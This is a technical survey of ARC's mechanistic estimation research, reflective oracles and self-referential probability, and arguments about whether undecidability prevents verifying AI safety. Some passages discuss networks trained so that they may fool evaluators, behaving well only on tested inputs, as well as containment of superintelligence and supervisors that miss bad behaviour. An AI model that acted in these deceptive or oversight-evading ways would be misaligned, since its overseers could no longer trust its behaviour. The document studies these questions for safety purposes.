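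This requirement caused problems in both cases the researchers studied. The first was the average product of several correlated, normally distributed variables. They proved that computing an accurate estimate as a linear combination of the features is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle. The second was the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products like the determinant but without the minus signs. A formula fitted by linear regression met the requirement but sometimes gave a negative estimate for a matrix of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural formula avoided negative estimates but did not meet the requirement. The researchers concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

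### Reasons and track records

A logical inductor would not automatically assign the twin prime conjecture a higher probability when given the argument above. It would start to rely on such arguments only after enough predictions based on them had turned out to be accurate. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues call this inductive reasoning and describe their own aim as deductive.

Sampling is also inductive, because it assumes that the cases it has not examined resemble those it has. ARC calls an estimator "mechanistic" if it never makes this assumption, though ARC has no formal definition of the term. Suppose a network takes 20-bit inputs, a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0, and we then test 100 inputs and get 1 every time. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator still uses 0 for the untested inputs, so it gives 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until someone supplies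 an argument that covers them.

ARC has a safety reason for wanting that seemingly perverse answer. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains that training has optimised a network's weights to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us. So good behaviour on the inputs we test may be poor evidence of good behaviour on other inputs.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

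A heuristic estimator can only help if there are good arguments to give it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect an explanation. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which always give different outputs for different inputs.

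The circuits have 3n input bits and 3n output bits. Let P be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. If n is 5, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs that end in five zeros. If a circuit assigned outputs at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 32 chance of giving an output that also ends in five zeros. The probability that none of them does is about (31/32)¹⁰²⁴, or roughly 1 in 10¹⁴. For larger n it is about e to the power −2ⁿ. Yet some circuits have P for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has P because it turns the final zeros into ones.

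The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a checking program, running in polynomial time, that takes a circuit and a piece of text called advice and behaves as follows:

- For every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

The advice explains why the circuit has P. It need not be a proof, because the program may accept some circuits that lack P. According to ARC, replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP = coNP means, roughly, that every logic puzzle without a solution has a short proof that it has none. ARC also suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. A proof would have to rule out circuits that have P by chance.

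A trained network is similarly surprising because a network with random weights would almost never perform as well. ARC hopes that every such surprise has an explanation that an estimator can use, for example to estimate rare failures. ARC has written that it might change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) state a version of the conjecture for neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, but take no position on whether it is true.

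ARC's working target is now the "matching sampling principle". It states, roughly, that every network has an explanation not much longer than the network itself, and that a mechanistic estimator given this explanation does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation. Unlike the six properties, this gives researchers a quantitative benchmark.

### Networks with random weights

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, beat that score for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP is a network made of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and, in the main experiments, replaces a negative result with 0. The researchers estimated each network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

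For a single unit whose weighted sum follows the standard normal distribution, calculus gives an average output of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without any sampling. For a whole network, the method describes the values in each layer by their cumulants, which are the averages, the covariances between pairs, and higher-order quantities that measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. It calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's and mostly ignores those above a chosen order, which extends the presumption of independence to larger groups of units.

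Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error, the best version of the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width (the number of units per layer). The proof covers networks whose units apply a polynomial to their weighted sum. The experiments used widths of up to 256 and five random networks for each setting, with about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages. For networks of width 256, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling when there were two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times better when there were four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

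To test estimates of rare events, the researchers made the last hidden layer output 1 if its weighted sum was above 3, and 0 otherwise. They limited computation to about what 5,695 samples would take. With that limit, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below 1 in 5,695. The new method's error stayed under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller, about 1 in 570,000. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1 in 5,695.

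These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In the current code, a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time. The method was also slightly less efficient than ordinary training when the researchers used it to train a small network to imitate a random one. They suggest this is because its guarantees cover random weights, and training makes the weights less random.

### Trained networks

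*AlgZoo*, released by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in January 2026, is a collection of very small trained networks. Those ARC has studied the most take a list of random numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Parameters | Numbers in list | Network's accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | about 99.99% | much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | roughly matches sampling |
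| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that matches sampling |

The smallest network gives each position a score, and the difference between the scores is linear in each of several regions of possible inputs. In most regions, the signs and sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. In the other two, a pair of coefficients agrees to about one part in 2,048, so the answer is wrong only where the numbers are almost equal. These errors form a thin wedge covering about 1 in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured error rate.

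In the largest of the three networks, the researchers worked out what five of the 16 units do. One of these tracks the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other units have denser connections, and the researchers could not turn their partial understanding into an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. They would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling's performance at estimating this network's accuracy, though language models can easily do the task the network performs.

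Practical progress on language models has come from better sampling. Wu and Hilton found that searching for inputs likely to cause the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's internal values, although both beat ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ by writing each as a product of larger conditional probabilities.

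### Doubts about the programme

One doubt about the no-coincidence principle is that some coincidences have no reason, and Jacob Hilton of ARC agrees in an online discussion that some don't. If 10 bits can describe about 1,000 possibilities and each has a 1% chance, about 10 should happen by luck. The principle concerns coincidences that happen much more often than such a count predicts. The personal notes *refuting NCP* suggest that the principle should hold for many compressible systems but not in general. Eric Neyman, also of ARC, reports experiments in which small circuits with property P had very obvious structure, but this is limited evidence about large circuits.

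Cryptography raises a harder problem. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what it does on each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would be hopeless. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that ARC should record structure as it forms during training, instead of trying to recover it from the finished network.

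ARC does not yet know how to do this. In the same overview, it admits that it lacks "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and calls continued failure "a huge red flag". Real inputs are another difficulty, because no formula describes what people ask a chatbot. ARC would use samples to learn about the inputs while still analysing the network mechanistically. It reasons that natural data, unlike a trained network, has not been optimised to fool us. ARC says it has spent very little time on this part.

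## Self-referential probability and reflective oracles

A reasoner that assigns probabilities to sentences has to deal with sentences about its own probabilities. A logical inductor settles on suitable prices for such sentences over many days. Researchers working with MIRI had earlier found two other methods that meet their conditions exactly, but no program can carry out either one in full. Both methods get around a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936.

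### Tarski's theorem

Suppose arithmetic had a formula True(x) that held of the codes of true sentences and of no other numbers. The diagonal lemma would then give a liar sentence L with

PA ⊢ L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).

If L is true, the formula does not hold of L's code, so it misses a true sentence. If L is false, the formula holds of L's code, so it includes a false sentence. Both cases contradict the assumption, so no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. If we replace "true" with "provable", L becomes Gödel's sentence, which a sound system does not prove, and no contradiction follows.

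Defining truth for a language therefore requires resources from outside that language, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* explains. The usual response is to define truth in a richer language, but defining truth for that language requires a third, and so on. Another response is to treat the liar as neither true nor false. In an excerpt on MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász object that this approach also leaves many sentences of real interest undefined, and that the language cannot express which ones. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), they gave such sentences probabilities instead.

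### A language with its own probabilities

Adding a symbol Pr to the language of arithmetic lets it express statements such as "Pr(⌜φ⌝) < ½". Let P be a coherent assignment of probabilities to all sentences of the extended language. Coherence alone does not connect the symbol Pr to P, which is a function we describe from outside the language. A coherent P could therefore give probability 1 to a sentence φ and also to the sentence "Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≠ 1".

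Christiano's group connected them with a reflection condition. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

For example, if P(φ) is 0.7, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that Pr(⌜φ⌝) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also to the statement that it lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001.

The formal counterpart of "my probability is below one half" is a sentence S that is provably equivalent to Pr(⌜S⌝) < ½. The condition determines its probability:

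- Suppose P(S) < ½. Taking a = −1 and b = ½, P is certain that Pr(⌜S⌝) < ½. This is equivalent to S, so P(S) = 1, which contradicts the assumption.
- Suppose P(S) > ½. Taking a = ½ and b = 2, P is certain that Pr(⌜S⌝) > ½. Then P is certain that S is false, so P(S) = 0, which again contradicts the assumption.

So P(S) is exactly ½. This would also lead to a contradiction if the condition used ≤ instead of <. We could then take both a and b to be ½, and P would be certain that Pr(⌜S⌝) is exactly ½ and therefore that S is false, so P(S) would be 0.

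With strict inequalities, P assigns probability 1 to Pr(⌜S⌝) lying within any given margin of ½. It assigns probability ½ to Pr(⌜S⌝) being slightly below ½, and probability ½ to its being exactly ½ or slightly above. Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, describes the same behaviour for "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The reasoner assigns about a 30% chance to its probability for the statement being slightly under 0.3.

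An early draft stated the theorem only for sentences that do not contain Pr. A reader pointed out that an assignment of only 0s and 1s would then satisfy it trivially. The proof also covered sentences that contain Pr, for which S shows that 0s and 1s are not enough.

*How to express self-referential probability* instead extends to probability the idea that some sentences are neither true nor false. For some sentences, its method determines only that the probability is between 0 and 1, inclusive.

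### Why a suitable assignment exists

For each coherent assignment P, let f(P) be the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every statement of the form a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b that is true when Pr is interpreted as P. P satisfies the reflection condition if it belongs to f(P).

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's theorem to maps that send each point to a set of points. It guarantees that some point belongs to its own set, provided that the space of points is compact and convex and the map meets three requirements:

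1. No f(P) is empty. If we interpret Pr as the function P, everything on P's list is true, so an assignment that gives all its weight to this interpretation is certain of the whole list.
2. Each f(P) is convex. If two assignments are certain of the list, so is any mixture of them.
3. The map has a closed graph. If P₁, P₂, … approach P, and Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, with each Qₙ in f(Pₙ), then Q is in f(P).

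The third requirement also depends on the inequalities being strict. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b for every large enough n. Those Qₙ then assign probability 1 to "a < Pr(⌜φ⌝) < b", and so does Q. This can fail with ≤. If the values Pₙ(φ) rise towards ½ without reaching it, then "Pr(⌜φ⌝) ≥ ½" is on the list for P but not on the list for any Pₙ, so Q need not assign it probability 1.

Kakutani's theorem shows that a suitable P exists, but not how to find it. No program could compute P, because P is coherent and no coherent assignment is computable.

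### Where self-trust still fails

Yudkowsky announced the result as a possible way around the Löbian obstacle, but cautioned that it had not resolved the obstacle. One remaining problem is that P satisfies its reflection condition but does not assign probability 1 to the general statement of that condition. *Walkthrough of definability of truth* notes that a contradiction would follow if it did.

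S shows how this happens. Suppose P assigned probability 1 to the claim that Pr satisfies the condition and obeys the laws of probability. By the argument above, P would then also assign probability 1 to Pr(⌜S⌝) being exactly ½, and therefore to S being false. This is impossible because P(S) is ½. An agent that uses P has accurate beliefs about each of its probabilities, but it cannot be certain of the general rule that makes them accurate.

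P also assigns probability 0 to the standard model of arithmetic. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves this with a sentence N equivalent to "Pr(⌜N⌝) < 1". If P(N) were below 1, the reflection condition would make P assign probability 1 to "Pr(⌜N⌝) < 1" and therefore to N, which is a contradiction. So P(N) = 1, and P assigns probability 1 to "Pr(⌜N⌝) < 1". But by the reflection condition, P also assigns probability 1 to the statements that Pr(⌜N⌝) is above 0.9, above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on. These statements cannot all be true in the standard model if Pr(⌜N⌝) is below 1.

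Together, these certainties imply that P assigns probability 1 to worlds in which Pr(⌜N⌝) is less than 1 by a positive amount smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Such worlds contain infinitely large "numbers" in addition to 0, 1, 2 and so on. Gaifman proposed his condition to exclude such beliefs.

The last step assumes countable additivity, which lets us combine infinitely many certainties into one. Without that assumption, the same article constructs a reflective assignment that uses only ordinary numbers. *On the Probabilistic Convention T* (Leitgeb 2008) had already proved a similar result about truth. It showed that a theory that gives φ and "φ is true" the same probability is consistent if probabilities only have to add up over finitely many cases.

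Replacing proofs with Christiano's probabilities also fails to prevent the procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves a button for its successors to press, so no one ever presses it (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014, *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*).

A reader of Yudkowsky's announcement found that the five-and-ten problem can also return. Let G be equivalent to "Pr(⌜G⌝) < 0.1", so that P(G) = 0.1. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it is worth 9 on average. Option B always pays 5. An agent that is certain to take B assigns probability 0 to taking A, and the reflection condition does not constrain its beliefs about G conditional on taking A. The agent may set that conditional probability of G above one half. It then values A at less than 5, so it takes B.

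### Reflective oracles

If two programs each try to predict the other by running it, neither finishes. A halting oracle does not help, because it answers questions only about ordinary programs, not programs that use the oracle. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) defined an oracle that can answer questions about programs with access to that same oracle.

These programs can flip coins as well as query the oracle. A query consists of a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a rational number p. It asks whether M returns 1 with a probability above p. The oracle is reflective if it answers every query as follows:

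| Probability that M returns 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| above p | yes |
| below p | no |
| exactly p | yes or no, possibly at random |

Suppose M queries the oracle about itself with p = 0.3, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If M returned 1 with probability above 0.3, the oracle would always answer yes, and M would never return 1. If the probability were below 0.3, the oracle would always answer no, and M would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 0.3, and the oracle answers yes 70% of the time. The oracle's random answers remove the contradiction in the same way that P's uncertainty about the exact value of Pr does.

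Fallenstein and colleagues used a version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. For certain finite sets of queries, they also showed how to construct a game whose Nash equilibria give the oracle's answers, so any method for finding equilibria can be used to find the answers.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Two deterministic programs cannot both predict each other correctly and play well, because whichever one loses would have won by making the other choice.

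Suppose instead that both programs can query a reflective oracle. The first program does best to choose heads if the second is more likely to choose heads than tails. It therefore queries the oracle about whether the second chooses heads with probability above ½, and chooses heads if the answer is yes. The second program queries the oracle about whether the first chooses tails with probability above ½, and also chooses heads if the answer is yes. Neither program runs the other, and each stops after one query.

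If the second player's probability of heads were above ½, the first would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and its probability of heads would be 0. If the probability were below ½, the first would always choose tails, so the second would always choose heads and the probability would be 1. The probability must therefore be exactly ½.

Because the second player chooses at random, the oracle's answer to its query must be random, which can happen only when the probability being queried equals the threshold. The first player therefore chooses tails with probability exactly ½. Both queries are at the threshold, and the oracle must give each of its two possible answers with equal probability.

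These choices form the game's only Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their queries reflectively, and that each equilibrium arises from some reflective oracle. Classical game theory starts with a list of players and assumes they can randomise. In this model, the players are ordinary parts of a program that describes the world, and the oracle supplies the randomness.

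The agents follow causal decision theory, so each treats the other's choice as fixed. As a result, no query reaches the threshold in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and both players defect even if they run identical code, whereas two FairBots cooperate.

Reflective oracles do not prevent procrastination either. In *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent must press a button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1, and may otherwise press it or not. At every stage, the oracle can consistently give probability 1 to a later press, even though no agent ever presses the button. The article mentions Fallenstein's suggestion to consider only goals for which very late actions make little difference. One commenter found the paradox hard to take seriously because it requires an infinite series of agents.

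### The grain-of-truth problem

In matching pennies, each player had the other's code. Players without that code have to learn about their opponents by watching them play. A Bayesian player starts with a probability for each strategy the opponent might be using and updates these probabilities as the game goes on. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, in infinitely repeated games, such players eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each gave the other's actual strategy a positive probability at the start. This condition is called a grain of truth.

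Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein give a small example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). It uses a list of strategies in which strategy t cooperates until round t or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The list also includes a strategy with no such final round, which defects only after the opponent does. If a player believes that its opponent uses one of these strategies, its own best strategy is also on the list. Two such players therefore have a grain of truth, and eventually either both cooperate forever or both defect forever.

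This no longer works if we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, to the list. The best strategy against the longer list is not on it, so two players who reason this way face opponents they had considered impossible. The problem is general, because finding the best reply to every strategy on a list usually takes more computing power than any of those strategies. Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, is itself uncomputable, so it never considers an environment that contains another AIXI.

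Leike and colleagues' solution is the class of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute, which includes every computable strategy. A weighted mixture of such programs is also such a program, so a player can query the oracle about the mixture's predictions. The player can also query the oracle to compare its own options, as in matching pennies. Its best strategy is therefore in the same class.

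Some programs in the mixture never return anything, so the oracle's definition has to cover them. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes if p is below 0.3 and no if p is above 0.5, and it may answer either way in between. In effect, it divides the remaining 0.2 probability between the two outputs.

Leike and colleagues showed that some reflective oracle is computable in the limit. Their algorithm searches for answers to more and more queries with increasing precision, and backtracks when the answers conflict. Reflective oracles therefore cannot serve as halting oracles. If they could, a program could use one to compute the limit-computable oracle's answer about the program itself, and then do the opposite.

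Players may also have to learn the rules of the game. A Bayesian player that wrongly thinks an action is disastrous may never try it and so never discover the mistake. Leike and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling, in which a player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. They proved that if every player does this, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any computable environment, even one they don't know at the start.

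Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), notes that this does not guarantee cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where constant defection is also an equilibrium. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on their initial beliefs and on chance.

Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor returned to the problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They constructed strategies that are computable in the limit and have a grain of truth in any computable game with a sequence of moves, whether or not the players know the rules. If an opponent in rock, paper, scissors usually plays rock, a player using such a strategy may start by playing paper more than a third of the time, which is the equilibrium rate. But when every player has a grain of truth, their play eventually comes close to an equilibrium.

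The theorem assumes that all the players use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. Suppose two drivers must each choose a side of the road. One reflective oracle makes everyone keep left, and another makes everyone keep right, so drivers with different oracles could collide. Reflective oracles can differ far more than this, because for any probability distribution over sequences, however uncomputable, some reflective oracle makes it computable.

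### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) used reflective oracles in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* to obtain agents that can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. These agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent, so it can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, as in evidential decision theory.

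Suppose an agent assigns probability r to its opponent making the same choice it does. With the payoffs used earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, it expects 2r from cooperating and r + 3(1 − r) = 3 − 2r from defecting. It therefore cooperates if r is above ¾, as it is when the agent knows its opponent is an exact copy.

The agents do not need to be told that they resemble each other, because they give simpler universes higher initial probabilities, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. Meulemans and colleagues proved that these initial beliefs always include some connection between the agent's own behaviour and its environment.

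They also proved that agents with a grain of truth converge, up to a small error, to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, where each agent makes the best choice according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to other agents' choices. An agent that never cooperates gets no direct evidence about what its cooperation would indicate, so convergence alone does not guarantee cooperation. The agents also have the same problems as evidential decision theory, such as the smoking lesion.

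### Universal prediction with a reflective oracle

Reflective oracles also help with prediction when no other agents are involved. Solomonoff induction combines a very wide class of hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions, but its predictions are harder to compute than the hypotheses themselves. Giving the hypotheses access to an ordinary oracle does not solve this problem, because the best predictor for the enlarged class is again harder to compute than the hypotheses in it.

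Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies a predictor that belongs to the class it predicts. The class consists of the probability distributions that programs with a fixed reflective oracle generate, once the oracle has divided up any missing probability. Because the predictor is in the class, its forecasts can be used to build further hypotheses in the class.

Suppose that every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it, and that the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's original method can fail to learn even this pattern, although a normalised version of it succeeds. Kusum's predictor learns the pattern for the following reason:

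1. Construct a hypothesis that applies the rule to the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the odd bits. This hypothesis is in the class.
2. Measure a forecaster's loss on each bit as −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that appeared. The predictor's total loss can exceed that of any hypothesis in the class by at most a fixed amount, which grows with the length of the hypothesis's description.
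3. On odd bits, the two have the same loss. On even bits, the hypothesis has no loss because it is always certain and correct.
4. The predictor's total loss on all the even bits, however long the sequence, is therefore at most that fixed amount.

If the amount is 100 bits, the predictor can give the correct even bit a probability of ½ or less at most 100 times, since each such forecast uses up at least one bit. This holds even if an adversary chooses the odd bits.

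Kusum also proves, in the other direction, that a best predictor can be chosen so that its forecasts alone are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class and nothing outside it. A program with access to the oracle can compute these forecasts to any accuracy it chooses. If the oracle is computable in the limit, a program without access to it can also approximate the forecasts, but it cannot in general compute how close its current approximation is.

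## What undecidability does and does not rule out for verifying AI

No program can decide, for every sentence, whether PA proves it, and no program can compute a coherent probability assignment. Both limits are closely related to the result that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Since an AI system is a program, some researchers have argued that nobody can verify that an advanced AI is safe.

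### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A yes-or-no question about programs is undecidable if no single program answers it correctly in every case. The best-known example is whether a given program eventually stops on a given input, which is called the halting problem.

Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program halts on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the code of any program p and uses H to check whether p halts when its input is its own code. D loops forever if H outputs yes and halts if H outputs no. When D runs on its own code, it therefore halts exactly when H outputs that it doesn't. H's output is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

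It follows that no program can decide for every program whether it is safe:

1. Suppose a program S could tell whether any given program ever does harm.
2. Take any program M and input x. Write a new program that runs M on x in isolation and then does something harmful, such as cutting off a hospital's power.
3. The new program does harm exactly if M halts on x.
4. S would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

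Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in 1953. He proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. Suppose a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and some program q has it. A program that runs M on x and then behaves like q has the property exactly when M halts on x, so an algorithm that decided the property would also decide halting. If the silent program has the property instead, the same argument works with a q that lacks it. Rice's theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 100 lines.

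### From all programs to one program

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied the argument about harm to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds. They call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when its program would harm people and lets it act otherwise. They assume that the superintelligence can simulate any program, that its input can be as complex as the state of the world, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms people. They conclude that no algorithm solves the containment problem, so any practical check must have some error rate, however small.

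Formal verification, the use of proofs to show that software works correctly, already succeeds for restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that such restrictions would make an AI useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. In a 2016 preprint of their paper, they granted that people run billions of programs every day without formal guarantees and are confident that nothing terrible will happen, but they doubted that we could be as confident about a superintelligence.

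The theorem in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* rules out a test that works for every program, but a developer needs an answer about only one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made this objection within weeks, in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Its example is a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which can be shown to be safe. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER adds that engineers could design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as subroutines.

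Even a system that does run arbitrary programs can be provably safe in a particular respect. Suppose a dam's controller takes its orders from a program T, which can be any program at all. The controller starts with the gates fully open and then repeats two steps forever:

1. Run one more step of T.
2. If T has just output a number, open the gates to that percentage, but use 30 if the number is below 30 and 100 if it is above 100.

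The gates are never less than 30% open. This is true at the start, and each round either leaves the gates alone or opens them to at least 30%, so by induction it is always true. PA can prove this for every T at once.

Yet no program can decide, for every T, whether the controller will ever move the gates. For any program M, we can choose a T that runs M and then outputs 30, so the gates move if and only if M halts. The controller can simulate any program, as Alfonseca's group assumes of a superintelligence, and its motors could shut the gates completely. The safety proof still holds because it doesn't depend on predicting T.

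The controller is unpredictable in some respects, but PA can still prove that the gates stay 30% open, which is what matters for the dam. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues argue from Gödel's and Turing's theorems, in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably, but an unpredictable AI can still have provable properties, as the controller does. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, concludes from Löb's theorem that a system's safety can't be completely verified. Löb's theorem limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness, but it doesn't prevent PA's proof about the gates.

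### Designing systems that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no test can sort all AI systems into aligned and misaligned ones. They propose building systems from components with proven properties, combined only in ways that preserve those properties. They also want every system to halt, because a system that never halts gives no output to judge.

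A standard neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of simple operations. If its inputs are L bits long, we could in principle check all 2ᴸ of them, but this is rarely feasible because the number doubles with every extra bit. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter. A "judge" function checks each input and output, and if it rejects them, the system returns a fallback output that the judge accepts. The filtered system then satisfies the judge on every input, whatever the network outputs. In their simplest example, a network outputs the probability that a picture shows a cat. Limiting the output to between 0 and 1 guarantees that the probability is valid, but not that it is accurate.

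Loops can break the guarantee that a computation halts. A language model writes until it produces an end marker, which might never happen, so developers stop it after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly also needs a limit on the number of calls.

These restrictions have drawbacks. Running the judge every time slows the system down, fallback outputs make it less useful, and a step limit ends some long tasks that would have succeeded. Halting makes the safety question decidable, but answering it may still take a lot of computation. A memory of one megabit has about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems so that a check needs closer to 2⁸⁰ steps.

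A system can be safe even if it doesn't always halt. In the dam example, T may run forever without producing a number, but the controller doesn't wait for it, because leaving the gates where they are is safe.

### What Trakhtenbrot's theorem adds

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that restricting AI to finite machines that halt moves the difficulty elsewhere without removing it. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list exactly the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as a table.

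The proof uses a table that records a complete run of a program M. Each row shows the memory at one moment. The first row contains the input, each later row follows from the one above by M's rules, and M has halted in the last row. Such a finite table exists exactly when M halts, and a first-order sentence can describe it. The negation of that sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. A program that listed all sentences true in every finite structure would thus also list every program that never halts. We could then solve the halting problem by running M while watching the list.

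Exhaustive search can determine whether a sentence is true in any one finite structure. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this is not enough for an AI that modifies itself, because the AI may move to a different finite configuration at each step, so a guarantee has to cover them all.

But Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a method that handles every claim about all finite structures. Many individual claims have short proofs. The proof about the dam's gates, for example, holds however much memory T uses.

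The size of real systems is a more practical problem. Gumbau Mezquita argues that checking even one fixed finite system can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe such problems have no fast general solution. His result assumes that describing a self-modifying AI and its safety requirements requires a highly expressive logic, and it applies to the worst case. A designer can try to avoid the worst case by choosing a system that is easy to check.

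### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a computable rule that turns every program into a successor. He makes three further assumptions:

- If two programs compute the same function, so do their successors.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and its successor is unsafe too.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

He proves that no program can then decide, for every program, whether the rule preserves its status, meaning that the program and its successor are either both safe or both unsafe. This follows from Rice's theorem, because preserving status depends only on what a program computes, and the property holds for the silent program but not for the safe program with an unsafe successor.

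From this he infers that even when we know a program is safe, no algorithm can decide in general whether its successor will be safe. The inference fails in his own example. There, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rule turns each program into one that gives no output for any input except possibly 0. No successor is safe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always right. The undecidable question in the example is whether the original program is safe.

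Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that we can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. The dam is a counterexample, because its gates would stay at least 30% open even if an AI replaced T with a new program every day. He accepts that his theorem need not apply when designers limit the permitted changes, though he regards this as giving up some capacity for self-improvement. For the dam, the AI gives up the ability to rewrite the controller's two steps.

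A supervisor that tests only finitely many inputs can miss bad behaviour on the rest, since a system could behave well on exactly the inputs tested at each stage. He also argues that a supervisor powerful enough to avoid this would itself need supervision, and so on. This argument overlooks supervisors that check proofs about a system's code. A proof can cover every input, and the program that checks it can be far simpler than the system.

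### Automatic gates for updates

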